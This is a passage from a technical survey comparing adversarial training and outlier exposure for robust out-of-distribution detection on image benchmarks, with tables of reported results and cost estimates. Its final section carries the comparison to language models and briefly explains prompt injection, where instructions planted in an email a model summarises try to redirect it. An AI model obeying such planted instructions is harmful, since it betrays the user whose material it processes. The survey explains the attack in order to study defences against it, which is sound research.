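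| Attacks, no mining | 2.7% | 44.3% | 51.5% | 70.3% |
| Mining and attacks | 1.7% | 20.6% | 32.3% | 38.7% |

Mining gives no protection by itself, but it roughly halves the misses once the network trains on attacked outliers. This is probably because most random outliers lie so far from the familiar data that they remain easy to detect after a small perturbation. A stronger attack, with 100 steps and five random starts instead of 40 steps and one start, raised ATOM's misses slightly above those in the table, to 26.9% of attacked outliers on CIFAR-10 and 45.1% on CIFAR-100.

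ACET and ATOM never attack familiar pictures in training, so they address only attacks on outliers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested ATOM with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers. Its AUROC was 91.4% on unaltered pictures and 49.8% with the outliers attacked, but only 3.3% with the CIFAR-10 pictures attacked.

Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, use a cheaper attack on synthetic outliers. They draw about 10,000 images from a GAN trained on the familiar data, and lower each image's energy with a single gradient step:

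$$\hat{x} = x' - \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x E(x')\big)$$

The network then trains on $\hat{x}$ with the usual uniform target. This improved detection of unaltered outliers on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and worked better than adding random noise, especially on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on familiar pictures was 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and 74.8% on CIFAR-100, close to the 94.5% and 75.5% for ordinary outlier exposure. Botschen and colleagues also tried perturbing familiar pictures to raise their energy, but performance fell significantly, so they left that step out.

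The training step was 0.5, about sixteen times 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A perturbation that large works more like strong data augmentation than like a defence against invisible changes. The networks resisted attacks on outliers better than networks trained with ordinary outlier exposure, but the test used only one-step FGSM, which would not reveal catastrophic overfitting, so this is weak evidence of robustness.

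### Attacking both sets

ALOE attacks familiar pictures as well. It adds the objective of standard adversarial training to the outlier term of ACET:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'+\delta),\,\mathcal{U}\big)\Big]$$

RATIO minimises the same objective with a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

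Lyons Keenan and colleagues show in two dimensions why both attacks might be necessary. Their familiar data fill two squares near the middle of a plane, one for each class. The outliers fill two more squares, at the upper left and lower right. Each square has sides of length 3, and the attacker may move a point by up to 1.5 in each coordinate. The squares are far enough apart that a perfect defence exists. They trained four small networks with outlier exposure and different consistency terms from TRADES:

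- **No attacks.** The network classified and detected every unaltered point correctly, but an attacker could push some points across both boundaries.
- **Attacks on familiar points.** Every reachable point around the two classes got the right label, but some perturbed outliers passed as familiar.
- **Attacks on outliers.** The protection was reversed. Outliers could no longer evade the detector, but attacks on familiar points still succeeded.
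- **Attacks on both.** The network classified and detected every reachable point correctly.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found more conflict between the two attacks. Attacking only the familiar points in training pushed the boundary outwards, while attacking only the outliers pulled it in and reduced the protection of familiar points. When a familiar picture and an outlier are less than twice the budget apart, the balls of allowed perturbations around them overlap, so no detector can be right everywhere in both.

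### How the earlier defences did at 8/255

ALOE's developers had tested it on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1/255. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained and tested it, along with several other defences, at 8/255. Their training outliers were photographs of food, and they averaged the results over eight test sets. These AUROC figures for CIFAR-10 use the highest softmax probability as the score, except for ATD, a newer method from the same paper, which has its own detector:

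| Training | Unaltered | Familiar attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 73.5% | 46.2% | 44.2% | 17.4% |
| The same, plus unaltered outliers | 78.0% | 54.4% | 52.7% | 28.5% |
| The same, plus attacked outliers (ALOE) | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| HAT, no outliers | 77.0% | 56.0% | 54.8% | 32.5% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

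Under the double attack, every earlier method did worse than guessing, whichever score it used, and the best reached 41.5%. A vision transformer with a distance-based score fell from 99.5% on unaltered pictures to 0.0%. Several defences stayed slightly above 50% when the attacker altered only one set.

The first three rows are the fairest test of whether outliers improve on standard adversarial training. Adding unaltered outliers raised the AUROC in every column. Attacking those outliers during training raised it further on unaltered pictures and when the familiar pictures were attacked, but made almost no difference when the test outliers were attacked. This is odd, because training on attacked outliers should help most against attacks on outliers. The food photographs used as training outliers may have been too different from most of the test sets for the protection to carry over. On CIFAR-100,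 attacking the training outliers again improved detection on unaltered pictures but made it slightly worse under the double attack (12.7% against 15.7%).

ATD gets varied outliers differently, by generating some of them. It starts with a HAT classifier and removes the last layer, leaving a network that turns pictures into features. A generator learns to produce artificial features, and a discriminator learns to tell familiar features from everything else. The discriminator trains on attacked familiar pictures, attacked real outliers, and generated features. Azizmalayeri and colleagues do not attack the generated features because the generator already makes them to fool the discriminator.

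An ablation shows how much ATD depends on robust features. With features from an ordinarily trained network, the AUROC under the double attack was 2.9%. With HAT features and an ordinarily trained discriminator, it was 51.1%. Training the discriminator adversarially raised it to 69.3%, and lowered the AUROC on unaltered pictures only slightly, from 94.7% to 94.3%.

### HALO: TRADES on both sets

HALO, by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, uses TRADES instead of standard adversarial training. Its objective is $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[\ell_{\text{ID}}] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}[\ell_{\text{OE}}]$, with

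$$\ell_{\text{ID}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big) + \beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(\tilde{x}),\tilde{y}\big)$$

$$\ell_{\text{OE}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'),\mathcal{U}\big) + \beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'),f(x'+\delta)\big)$$

The helper example $\tilde{x}$ and its label $\tilde{y}$ come from HAT. The default weights are $\eta = 2$, $\beta = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. Without the helper term, HALO is TRADES on familiar pictures plus a version of TRADES on outliers that replaces the correct label with a uniform prediction.

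Unlike ALOE, HALO can weight stability and low confidence on outliers separately. Suppose the network gives each of three classes a probability of one third on an unaltered outlier, and an attack changes this to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. ALOE's outlier loss is 3.08. HALO's first term is zero and the divergence in its second term is 1.98, which is ALOE's loss minus $\ln 3$. For this outlier, the two objectives push the attacked prediction in the same direction. Now suppose the prediction is 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 with or without an attack. HALO's second term, which measures consistency, is zero, and only the first term, at 0.70, pushes the network to be less confident.

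Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained all the methods on a ResNet-18, with the same ImageNet photographs as outliers for the methods that use them. They attacked each detector with 40 steps of PGD at 8/255. The AUROC figures below are for CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers:

| Training | Unaltered | Familiar attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
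| Outlier exposure | 90.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| TRADES | 71.7% | 57.3% | 58.6% | 44.5% |
| ALOE | 73.8% | 50.8% | 53.7% | 31.9% |
| ATD | 80.1% | 53.6% | 60.5% | 35.0% |
| HALO | 83.4% | 66.9% | 67.5% | 48.9% |

ALOE barely improves on TRADES for unaltered pictures and does much worse under every attack, although TRADES never trains on outliers. Merging the two methods therefore does not guarantee the benefits of both. But ALOE builds on standard adversarial training, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that adding outliers improved that method. The comparison may mostly show that TRADES is a better starting point for detection than standard adversarial training. This would make sense, because a detection attack changes the network's confidence, and TRADES directly penalises such changes, while standard adversarial training only penalises a low probability for the correct label.

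HALO beats TRADES in every column. Its advantage is 11.7 points on unaltered pictures and about 9 when the attacker alters one set, but only 4.4 under the double attack, where HALO still does slightly worse than guessing. On unaltered pictures, HALO scores 7.2 points lower than plain outlier exposure, so someone who expects no attacks would do better with the latter.

HALO's robustness does not seem to come from gradients that are hard for an attack to follow. Tripling the number of PGD steps lowered its average AUROC under the double attack by less than a tenth of a point. Attacking HALO with perturbations computed on ATD, or with a method that uses no gradients, did much less damage than running PGD on HALO itself. If HALO's gradients were hard to follow, those attacks would probably have done more damage.

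### Is the gain from the outliers or from the helper term?

HALO adds both outliers and helper examples to TRADES. To separate their effects, Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained four versions and chose the weights so that all had a robust accuracy of about 47% to 48%. These are average AUROC figures over six sets of test outliers, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data:

| Training | Unaltered | Familiar attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
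|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 71.9% | 57.6% | 60.8% | 46.3% |
| TRADES with helper (HAT) | 76.3% | 58.2% | 62.6% | 43.7% |
| TRADES with outliers | 90.2% | 75.7% | 77.9% | 58.8% |
| TRADES with both (HALO) | 92.0% | 77.6% | 80.2% | 60.4% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the outliers. Adding them to TRADES raises the AUROC by 18 points on unaltered pictures and 13 under the double attack. The helper term then adds about two points in each column, but this increase cannot be attributed to the helper term alone, because the versions with it also used a consistency weight of 3 instead of 6.

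Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tried helper examples for outliers, by analogy with HAT, but this reduced the AUROC under the double attack from 60.4% to 51.1%. They suggest that helper examples make the network less stable just outside the budget, which does little harm for familiar pictures because test pictures resemble training pictures. But in their explanation, test outliers may look quite different from training outliers, so the network benefits from a wider safe region around them.

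The same experiment on CIFAR-100 gave a much less favourable result:

| Training | Unaltered | Familiar attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 69.5% | 47.6% | 48.7% | 30.0% |
| TRADES with outliers | 77.2% | 49.6% | 49.4% | 26.7% |
| TRADES with both (HALO) | 77.2% | 52.0% | 52.0% | 30.1% |

On this dataset, the outliers still improve detection by almost 8 points on unaltered pictures, but by two points or less under a single attack, and they make it worse under the double attack. The helper term only brings the AUROC back to the level of TRADES alone.

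The number of classes explains little of the difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained HALO on only the first 25 classes of CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the outliers. The AUROC under the double attack was 30.7%, compared with 24.1% with all 100 classes. They suspect the variety of the images matters more.

Results on an easier task suggest the opposite. With German traffic signs as the familiar data and textures as the outliers, HALO had an AUROC of 99.8% on unaltered pictures and 94.3% under the double attack. TRADES had 93.8% and 59.5%, and outlier exposure had 98.8% and 0.4%. The combination did at least as well as outlier exposure on unaltered pictures and was far more robust than TRADES. Traffic signs resemble one another and look nothing like textures, so a detector has plenty of room to separate the two even after both have been shifted by 8/255.

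### Outliers made to fit the familiar data

ACET's results varied greatly with its training outliers, which suggests choosing them for each task. Mirzaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason to prefer outliers close to the familiar data. Suppose familiar inputs are spread around 0 on a line and test outliers around 4, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can move any input by 0.5. If the training outliers are centred on 4, the best boundary is at 2, and attacks succeed on 6.7% of both familiar inputs and test outliers. If the training outliers are centred on 6, the boundary moves to 3. Attacks then succeed on only 0.6% of familiar inputs but on 30.9% of test outliers, and the average error rises to 15.7%.

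Their method, RODEO, makes outliers in four steps:

1. It finds words close in meaning to each class name, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds descriptions of damage, such as "a broken screw".
2. It adds noise to a familiar picture and has a diffusion model remove the noise again, while an image-and-text model steers the result towards one of those descriptions.
3. It discards results that still match the original class too well.
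4. It trains a classifier with an extra class, attacking both the familiar pictures and the generated outliers.

Mirzaei and colleagues compared these outliers with ImageNet photographs, using the same adversarial training for both. In this test, one class at a time was familiar and the other classes in the same dataset were the outliers. The attack altered both sets, at 8/255 for the small images and 2/255 for the medical scans:

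| Familiar data | ImageNet outliers, unaltered | ImageNet outliers, attacked | Generated outliers, unaltered | Generated outliers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 69.3% | 87.4% | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.6% | 64.5% | 79.6% | 62.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 90.0% | 42.8% | 99.4% | 94.6% |
| Head scans | 61.8% | 1.3% | 87.3% | 68.6% |

Generating special outliers barely improved detection on the two CIFAR sets, which resemble small ImageNet photographs, but it helped greatly on digits and head scans, especially under attack. Adversarial training on unsuitable outliers can evidently leave a detector with almost no robustness. Even the generated outliers are not always good enough. For photographs of industrial parts, the AUROC was 61.5% on unaltered pictures and 14.9% under attack.

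Mirzaei and colleagues also trained on the generated outliers without adversarial attacks, and report that this improved detection of unaltered outliers. RODEO therefore involves the same compromise as HALO.

Adapting the training outliers did not solve near-OOD detection under attack. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the test outliers, RODEO's AUROC was 75.6% on unaltered pictures and 37.8% under the double attack, compared with 82.0% and 37.1% for ATD.

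### Guarantees and stable features

A detector that survives PGD may still fail under a better attack. Certified detection avoids this uncertainty by calculating a limit on the network's confidence that holds everywhere in the ball. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) did this with GOOD, in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*. GOOD tracks the range of values that each layer can produce when the input varies within the budget. During training, it penalises the largest possible difference between logits around each outlier. If no logit can exceed another by more than 0.5 in a three-class network, the highest possible confidence is

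$$\frac{1}{1 + 2e^{-0.5}} = 0.45$$

No attack within the budget can then give that outlier a higher confidence than a photograph with a confidence of 0.9. But the guarantee does not cover the photograph, so an attacker may still be able to lower its confidence.

ProoD, from Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein's *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022), adds a separate certified detector to an ordinary classifier. Its prediction is an average of the classifier's output and a uniform distribution, weighted by the detector's probability that the input is familiar. The ideal prediction of outlier exposure has the same form. If the detector guarantees that this probability is at most 0.3 throughout the ball, the final confidence on three classes cannot exceed $0.3 + 0.7/3 \approx 0.53$. The classifier needs no adversarial training, so it can keep its clean accuracy.

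For CIFAR-10, both methods used a budget of 0.01 on pixel values from 0 to 1, or about 2.6/255. A guarantee at that budget does not cover attacks at 8/255. It is also not directly comparable to an AUROC measured under PGD, because a certificate gives a lower bound on performance under attack, while PGD gives an upper bound.

*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) introduces AROS, which tries to make the features themselves stable. AROS passes the features through a neural ordinary differential equation, a layer that moves them continuously along a learned path. Training encourages familiar inputs and artificial outliers to settle at separate stable points, so that a slightly perturbed input drifts back to the right one. The paper reports an AUROC under attack of 80.1% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, compared with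 37.8% for RODEO. Such a large improvement deserves caution, since the similar Neural ODE block on RobustBench lost its apparent gain under an adapted attack.

### Which results can be compared?

Most of these studies report an AUROC or an error rate "under attack", but they differ in what the attacker may do:

| Study that introduced | Inputs attacked in testing | Budget | PGD steps | Training outliers |
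|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | Outliers | 8/255 | 40 | 80 Million Tiny Images |
| ATD | Either set or both | 8/255 | 100 for ATD, 10 for the others | Food photographs, generated features |
| RODEO | Both sets | 8/255, or 2/255 for large images | 1,000 | Generated for each task |
| HALO | Either set or both | 8/255 | 40 | ImageNet photographs |

ATOM's 88.9% AUROC under attack on CIFAR-10 and HALO's 60.4% therefore measure different things. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested ATOM against the double attack, its AUROC was below 3% on every test set.

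The choice of test outliers can matter as much as the attack. In the HALO study, ATD had an AUROC of 95.5% under the double attack when the outliers were handwritten digits, but between 35% and 46% on the other five sets. Its average was 48.9% across all six sets and 39.6% without the digits. ATD's feature network in this study also lacked the extra training images that ATD's developers had used. With those images restored, ATD's AUROC on CIFAR-100 outliers rose from 35.0% to 44.7%, while HALO reached 49.4% with the same images.

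The choice of detection score has a similar effect. Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured from 25.8% to 41.5% for a single HAT network under the double attack, depending only on which score they used.

Even results for the same method on the same pair of datasets differ between studies. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the HALO study reports an AUROC of 31.9% for ALOE under the double attack, while the RODEO study reports 16.1%. The RODEO study also gives two different averages for ALOE over all test sets. Its summary table gives 97.8% on unaltered pictures and 5.0% under attack, but its detailed results give 84.3% and 27.8%. The summary figures almost exactly match ATOM's row in the detailed results, so the labels were probably mixed up.

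## What does each method cost?

Adversarial training takes far more computation than outlier exposure and usually loses more accuracy on ordinary inputs. Outlier exposure takes little computation, but it needs a suitable collection of outliers. Both methods have weights to tune, and each new setting requires another training run.

### Computation

Most of the compute in training goes to passing pictures forwards through the network to compute the loss and backwards to compute gradients. If one forward and backward pass on a batch of familiar pictures takes 1 unit of compute, an ordinary update takes 1 unit. Ten-step PGD takes 11 units, ten to find the perturbations and one to update the weights. Attacking an equal batch of outliers as well brings the total to 22. Plain outlier exposure only enlarges the batch, so it takes 2 units with an equal number of outliers and 3 with the usual two outliers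 per familiar picture.

The length of the run matters too. Hendrycks and colleagues trained their CIFAR classifiers for 100 passes through the data, then fine-tuned them with outliers for ten. With runs of that length, the totals would be:

| Training | Cost per update | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 100 |
| Ordinary, then outlier exposure for ten passes | 1, then 3 | 130 |
| Outlier exposure from the start | 3 | 300 |
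| Single-step adversarial training | 2 | 200 |
| Ten-step adversarial training | 11 | 1,100 |
| The same, with an equal batch of attacked outliers | 22 | 2,200 |

The figures for attacks are slightly too high because an attack step doesn't need weight gradients, but TRADES also has to process the clean images at each update.

The short fine-tune detects outliers somewhat less well than training with them from the start. On CIFAR-10, when catching 95% of outliers, the fine-tuned network of Hendrycks and colleagues wrongly flagged 9.5% of familiar pictures, compared with 6.2% for a network trained with outliers from the start.

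### What fast and sparse training save

Replacing ten attack steps with one would cut the cost of an update from 11 to 2, but single-step training risks catastrophic overfitting. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty fast methods with PGD training, using the same network and schedule for each dataset and no extra data. These are some of the results, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack:

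| Training | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10, minutes | Tiny-ImageNet, robust | Tiny-ImageNet, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 50.5% | 117 | 19.8% | 476 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 43 | 19.9% | 191 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 49 | 10.2% | 255 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.6% | 30 | 18.7% | 167 |
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 33 | 14.9% | 135 |

LIET, which removes label information to prevent catastrophic overfitting, was about as robust as PGD training and took around 40% of the time. But its clean accuracy was lower by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 3.3 on Tiny-ImageNet and 7.2 on CIFAR-100. Pan and Yao also helped to develop LIET, so an independent test would be useful.

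They conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but this depends partly on the baseline. The PGD row above uses weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights during training. Without it, PGD training reached only 44.3% on CIFAR-10. The fast methods all used weight averaging, so the fair comparison is with PGD training that also used it, and no fast method beat that on either CIFAR set.

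Some fast methods are unreliable. NuAT did well on CIFAR-10 but was about half as robust as PGD training on Tiny-ImageNet. Another method, ELLE, had a standard deviation of 25 points in robust accuracy over three runs on CIFAR-10. Restarting a failed run uses up much of the time saved.

Sparse fine-tuning saves memory instead. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) start from a pretrained network and make one adversarial pass through the data to find the weights with the largest gradients. They then continue adversarial training on only those weights, about 5% of the total, and freeze the rest. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this reduced peak memory from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB. Robust accuracy was 41.6%, compared with 41.2% for training all the weights, but clean accuracy fell from 85.0% to 82.6%.

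It saved almost no time, taking 1.114 seconds per step instead of 1.118. The attack still has to go through the whole network, and so does the update's backward pass. The extra pass to select the weights takes more time than this saves.

### Accuracy on ordinary inputs

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks on RobustBench, published between 2018 and 2024, with published figures for ordinarily trained networks. Comparing each robust network with an ordinary one of the same architecture gives the best estimate of what robustness costs. The gaps below are averages in percentage points:

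| Test set and budget | Robust networks | Gap, all matches | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 networks) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 networks) |

Only 90 of the matches are exact. For another 94 networks, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the same architecture and used the accuracy of a related architecture. WideResNet-70-16, for example, is compared with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. Two networks had no match. The approximate matches matter most on CIFAR-100, where they make up 28 of the 38 matches. The accuracy gap there is smaller among exact matches, but this doesn't prove that the approximate ones exaggerate the gap, since the two averages cover different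 robust networks.

The comparison may also understate the loss in clean accuracy in some cases. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks were trained on extra data, which should have raised their clean accuracy. The ImageNet baselines use older training recipes, although better ones exist for the same architectures.

Wang and colleagues' sparse fine-tuning experiments give a more direct comparison, because the robust network starts from the ordinary one. Full adversarial training lowered the vision transformer's clean accuracy from 96.3% to 85.0% on CIFAR-10, from 86.1% to 64.1% on CIFAR-100, and from 80.9% to 58.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. These losses are larger than the averages in *VanillaBench*, perhaps because the training used no extra data.

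Outlier exposure usually lowers accuracy much less than adversarial training does. In the original CIFAR-10 experiment, fine-tuning raised the classification error from 5.16% to 5.27%. But clean accuracy doesn't measure every loss. Li and colleagues found a much larger drop in accuracy on known classes whose appearance had changed, and HALO detected unaltered outliers less well than plain outlier exposure did.

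### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust, however much data it is trained on. Each input has one strong feature, equal to $+1$ or $-1$, which matches the label 95% of the time. It also has $d$ weak features, which are random with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $\eta$ for one class and $-\eta$ for the other.

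With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature is almost useless. But the average of all of them has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, and its sign gives the correct label 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can move every mean from 0.03 to −0.03, which cuts accuracy to 0.13%. The same attacker cannot change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

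A cleverer classifier cannot escape the conflict. In 5% of clean inputs, the strong feature points to the wrong class. To have 99% clean accuracy, a classifier may follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of these, since each one it follows is an error. Under attack, the weak features of every input look as if they came from the other class. The other 95% of inputs, where the strong feature is right, now look just like those rare clean inputs. The classifier will again follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of them, so its robust accuracy is at most $0.95 \times 0.2 = 19\%$. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the clean error is at most $\delta$,

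$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

for any attacker whose budget is at least $2\eta$. With 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) argues that a sufficiently flexible classifier loses little accuracy when it is made robust. It builds on a reply by Nakkiran, who showed that linear classifiers could not be both accurate and robust on a particular problem, and blamed their simplicity. The paper allows any decision boundary and compares the most robust one with the one that makes the fewest clean errors. If the boundary with the fewest clean errors has corners, the distance between the two boundaries is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. If it is smooth, the distance is at most proportional to $\epsilon$.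 Cutting the budget to a quarter would therefore halve the first limit and quarter the second.

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, not just linear ones as Morris and colleagues describe it. The two results are still compatible. The limits that Morris and colleagues prove are informative when the budget is small, and they require class probabilities to vary continuously, which a two-valued feature doesn't allow. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, the budget is as large as the distance between the class means. If the attacker could change each feature by only 0.01, the average of the weak features would still be right 97.7% of the time, and most of the conflict between accuracy and robustness would disappear.

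A limited training set is another possible cause, and Morris and colleagues note that Raghunathan and colleagues studied the trade-off in that setting. But a shortage of data does not seem to be the whole cause, because more data did not narrow the gap. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy with few training examples, especially on handwritten digits, and reduced it with many.

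*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a weaker requirement, probabilistic robustness, which lets the classifier be wrong on a small share of the perturbations in the ball. This conflicts less with accuracy and takes considerably less computation than adversarial training. It suits random disturbances better than attacks, because an attacker needs only one perturbation that works.

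For photographs, some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable at a perturbation size of 8/255. But people can still recognise most of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that the best network gets wrong, so much of the current loss probably comes from how networks learn.

### Data

Adversarial training may need more examples than ordinary training to work on new inputs, a result that Tsipras and colleagues credit to Schmidt and colleagues (2018). Robust overfitting and the benefit of extra photographs are both consistent with this. To carry their theoretical limits over to a finite training set, Morris and colleagues need at least about $\epsilon^{-1.5d}$ examples for inputs with $d$ values. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that is more than $10^{6900}$. The practical requirement is far smaller because real photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, but we can't work out how much smaller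 from the theorem.

Synthetic pictures are the usual substitute for real ones. Pan and Yao excluded them from their benchmark, partly because a very large set may contain some that closely resemble the test pictures, which would inflate the scores.

Outlier exposure can work with 50,000 varied pictures and needs no class labels, but the pictures should not show the familiar classes. *Taylor Outlier Exposure* measures what happens when they do. The auxiliary sets in its experiments mixed random web pictures with familiar ones. These are average AUROC figures over six sets of test outliers:

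| Genuine outliers in the auxiliary set | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, Taylor | CIFAR-100, plain | CIFAR-100, Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.2% | 97.5% | 71.9% | 84.6% |
| 10% | 95.6% | 98.1% | 74.6% | 88.0% |
| 50% | 98.3% | 98.7% | 85.0% | 91.2% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 89.4% | 91.6% |
| 100% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 90.0% | 91.6% |

Without outlier training, the AUROC was 91.8% on CIFAR-10 and 79.5% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, plain outlier exposure with a heavily contaminated set was therefore worse than no outlier training. A set with 10% familiar pictures did almost no harm on either dataset, so a careful but imperfect clean-up is probably enough.

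Familiar pictures do so much damage because the network is usually very sure about them, which makes their outlier loss large. Suppose a real truck has got into the auxiliary set, and the network gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of one in a million each. The uniform-target loss is 9.2, compared with 1.2 for an outlier with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The Taylor method replaces each $-\ln p_k$ with the first $t$ terms of its Taylor series:

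$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Taylor}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{n=1}^{t}\frac{(1-p_k)^n}{n}$$

(The paper prints $n!$ instead of $n$ in the denominator, but that sum would not approach $-\ln p_k$.) With $t = 20$, the truck's loss falls to 2.4 and its gradient almost vanishes, while the loss on the uncertain outlier hardly changes. The drawback is that the method also barely corrects some of the outliers that most need it, such as a school bus that the network confidently calls a truck.

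Much of the early work used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that its creators withdrew in 2020 because it contained offensive labels and pictures. *Taylor Outlier Exposure* still used 300,000 of its pictures. Researchers who switch to another collection cannot expect the same results, because detection depends heavily on the choice of outliers.

### Tuning

Raising $\beta$ in TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, makes predictions more stable under attack but less confident on clean pictures. In the earlier example, "dog" had a probability of 0.9 on the clean picture and 0.6 under attack. Lowering the clean probability to 0.6 reduces the total loss when $\beta$ is above about 1.8.

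In outlier exposure, raising $\lambda$ gives up confidence on familiar pictures that resemble outliers. An ideal network behaves as if the outliers were $\lambda$ times as common as they are. Suppose a certain kind of picture is equally common in the familiar data and the outliers, and always shows a truck when it is familiar. With three classes, the ideal probability of "truck" is

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\cdot\frac{1}{3}$$

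This is 0.78 for $\lambda = 0.5$, 0.67 for $\lambda = 1$ and 0.56 for $\lambda = 2$. "Truck" is still the most likely label, so accuracy doesn't have to fall, but the detector is more likely to reject these trucks. Confidence doesn't change for pictures that resemble no outlier. A real network has limited capacity and may lose accuracy as well.

Trying five values of $\lambda$ with the short fine-tune takes 150 units of compute on top of the original training. Trying five values of $\beta$ with ten-step attacks takes at least 5,500 units. HALO has three weights, so testing three values of each in every combination takes 27 runs. If each run uses attacks on equal batches of familiar pictures and outliers, the 27 runs together take almost 600 times as much compute as ordinary training.

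Fast adversarial training reduces the compute needed for each trial but can require more trials to find good settings. Teymourian and colleagues tested several fast methods on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, using the best settings from earlier work. N-FGSM, which had reached 47.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Pan and Yao's benchmark, reached 1.9% on PathMNIST. SORA reached 35.5% with the same settings as on every other dataset. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings for the older methods, but they either found none that worked well on PathMNIST or found ones that greatly reduced performance on other datasets, such as CIFAR-10.

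## Does the comparison carry over to language models?

Outlier exposure carries over exactly to a language model that sorts text into fixed classes, such as "safe" and "unsafe". Both methods also have counterparts for models that write free text, but these match the originals less closely. Some language-model experiments change the training data and the loss one at a time, which directly tests how much each contributes.

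### Text, budgets and answers

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It writes a response one token at a time. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as an image classifier, applied to each token of a target response. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

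PGD can change a pixel value slightly, from 100 to 102 for example, but tokens are discrete, so it can't change the word "dog" slightly in the same way. This makes searching for a harmful change to text slow. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the fastest gradient-based searches take about one GPU-minute per example. At that rate, one pass through the paper's 19,157 training examples would take about 320 GPU-hours.

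Text also has no agreed equivalent of a budget of 8/255. Adding the word "not" can reverse a request, while adding a whole paragraph may leave the right response unchanged. Work on prompt injection avoids this problem by limiting where the attacker can write instead of how much. A prompt injection is an instruction placed in material that a model processes for someone else, such as an email it has to summarise. The attacker controls the email but not the user's request. The right response is the one the model would have given without the injection, just as a perturbed picture of a dog keeps the label "dog".

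The output also differs for language models, because a request can have many good responses, and a refusal may be either the right answer or a failure to help.

| Image classifiers | Language models | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | The same loss on a text classifier | Exact |
| PGD on pixel values | Perturbing the model's internal vectors | Same mathematics, but the result may match no text |
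| Attacked pictures with their original labels | Hostile text with good responses | Same structure, but no agreed budget |
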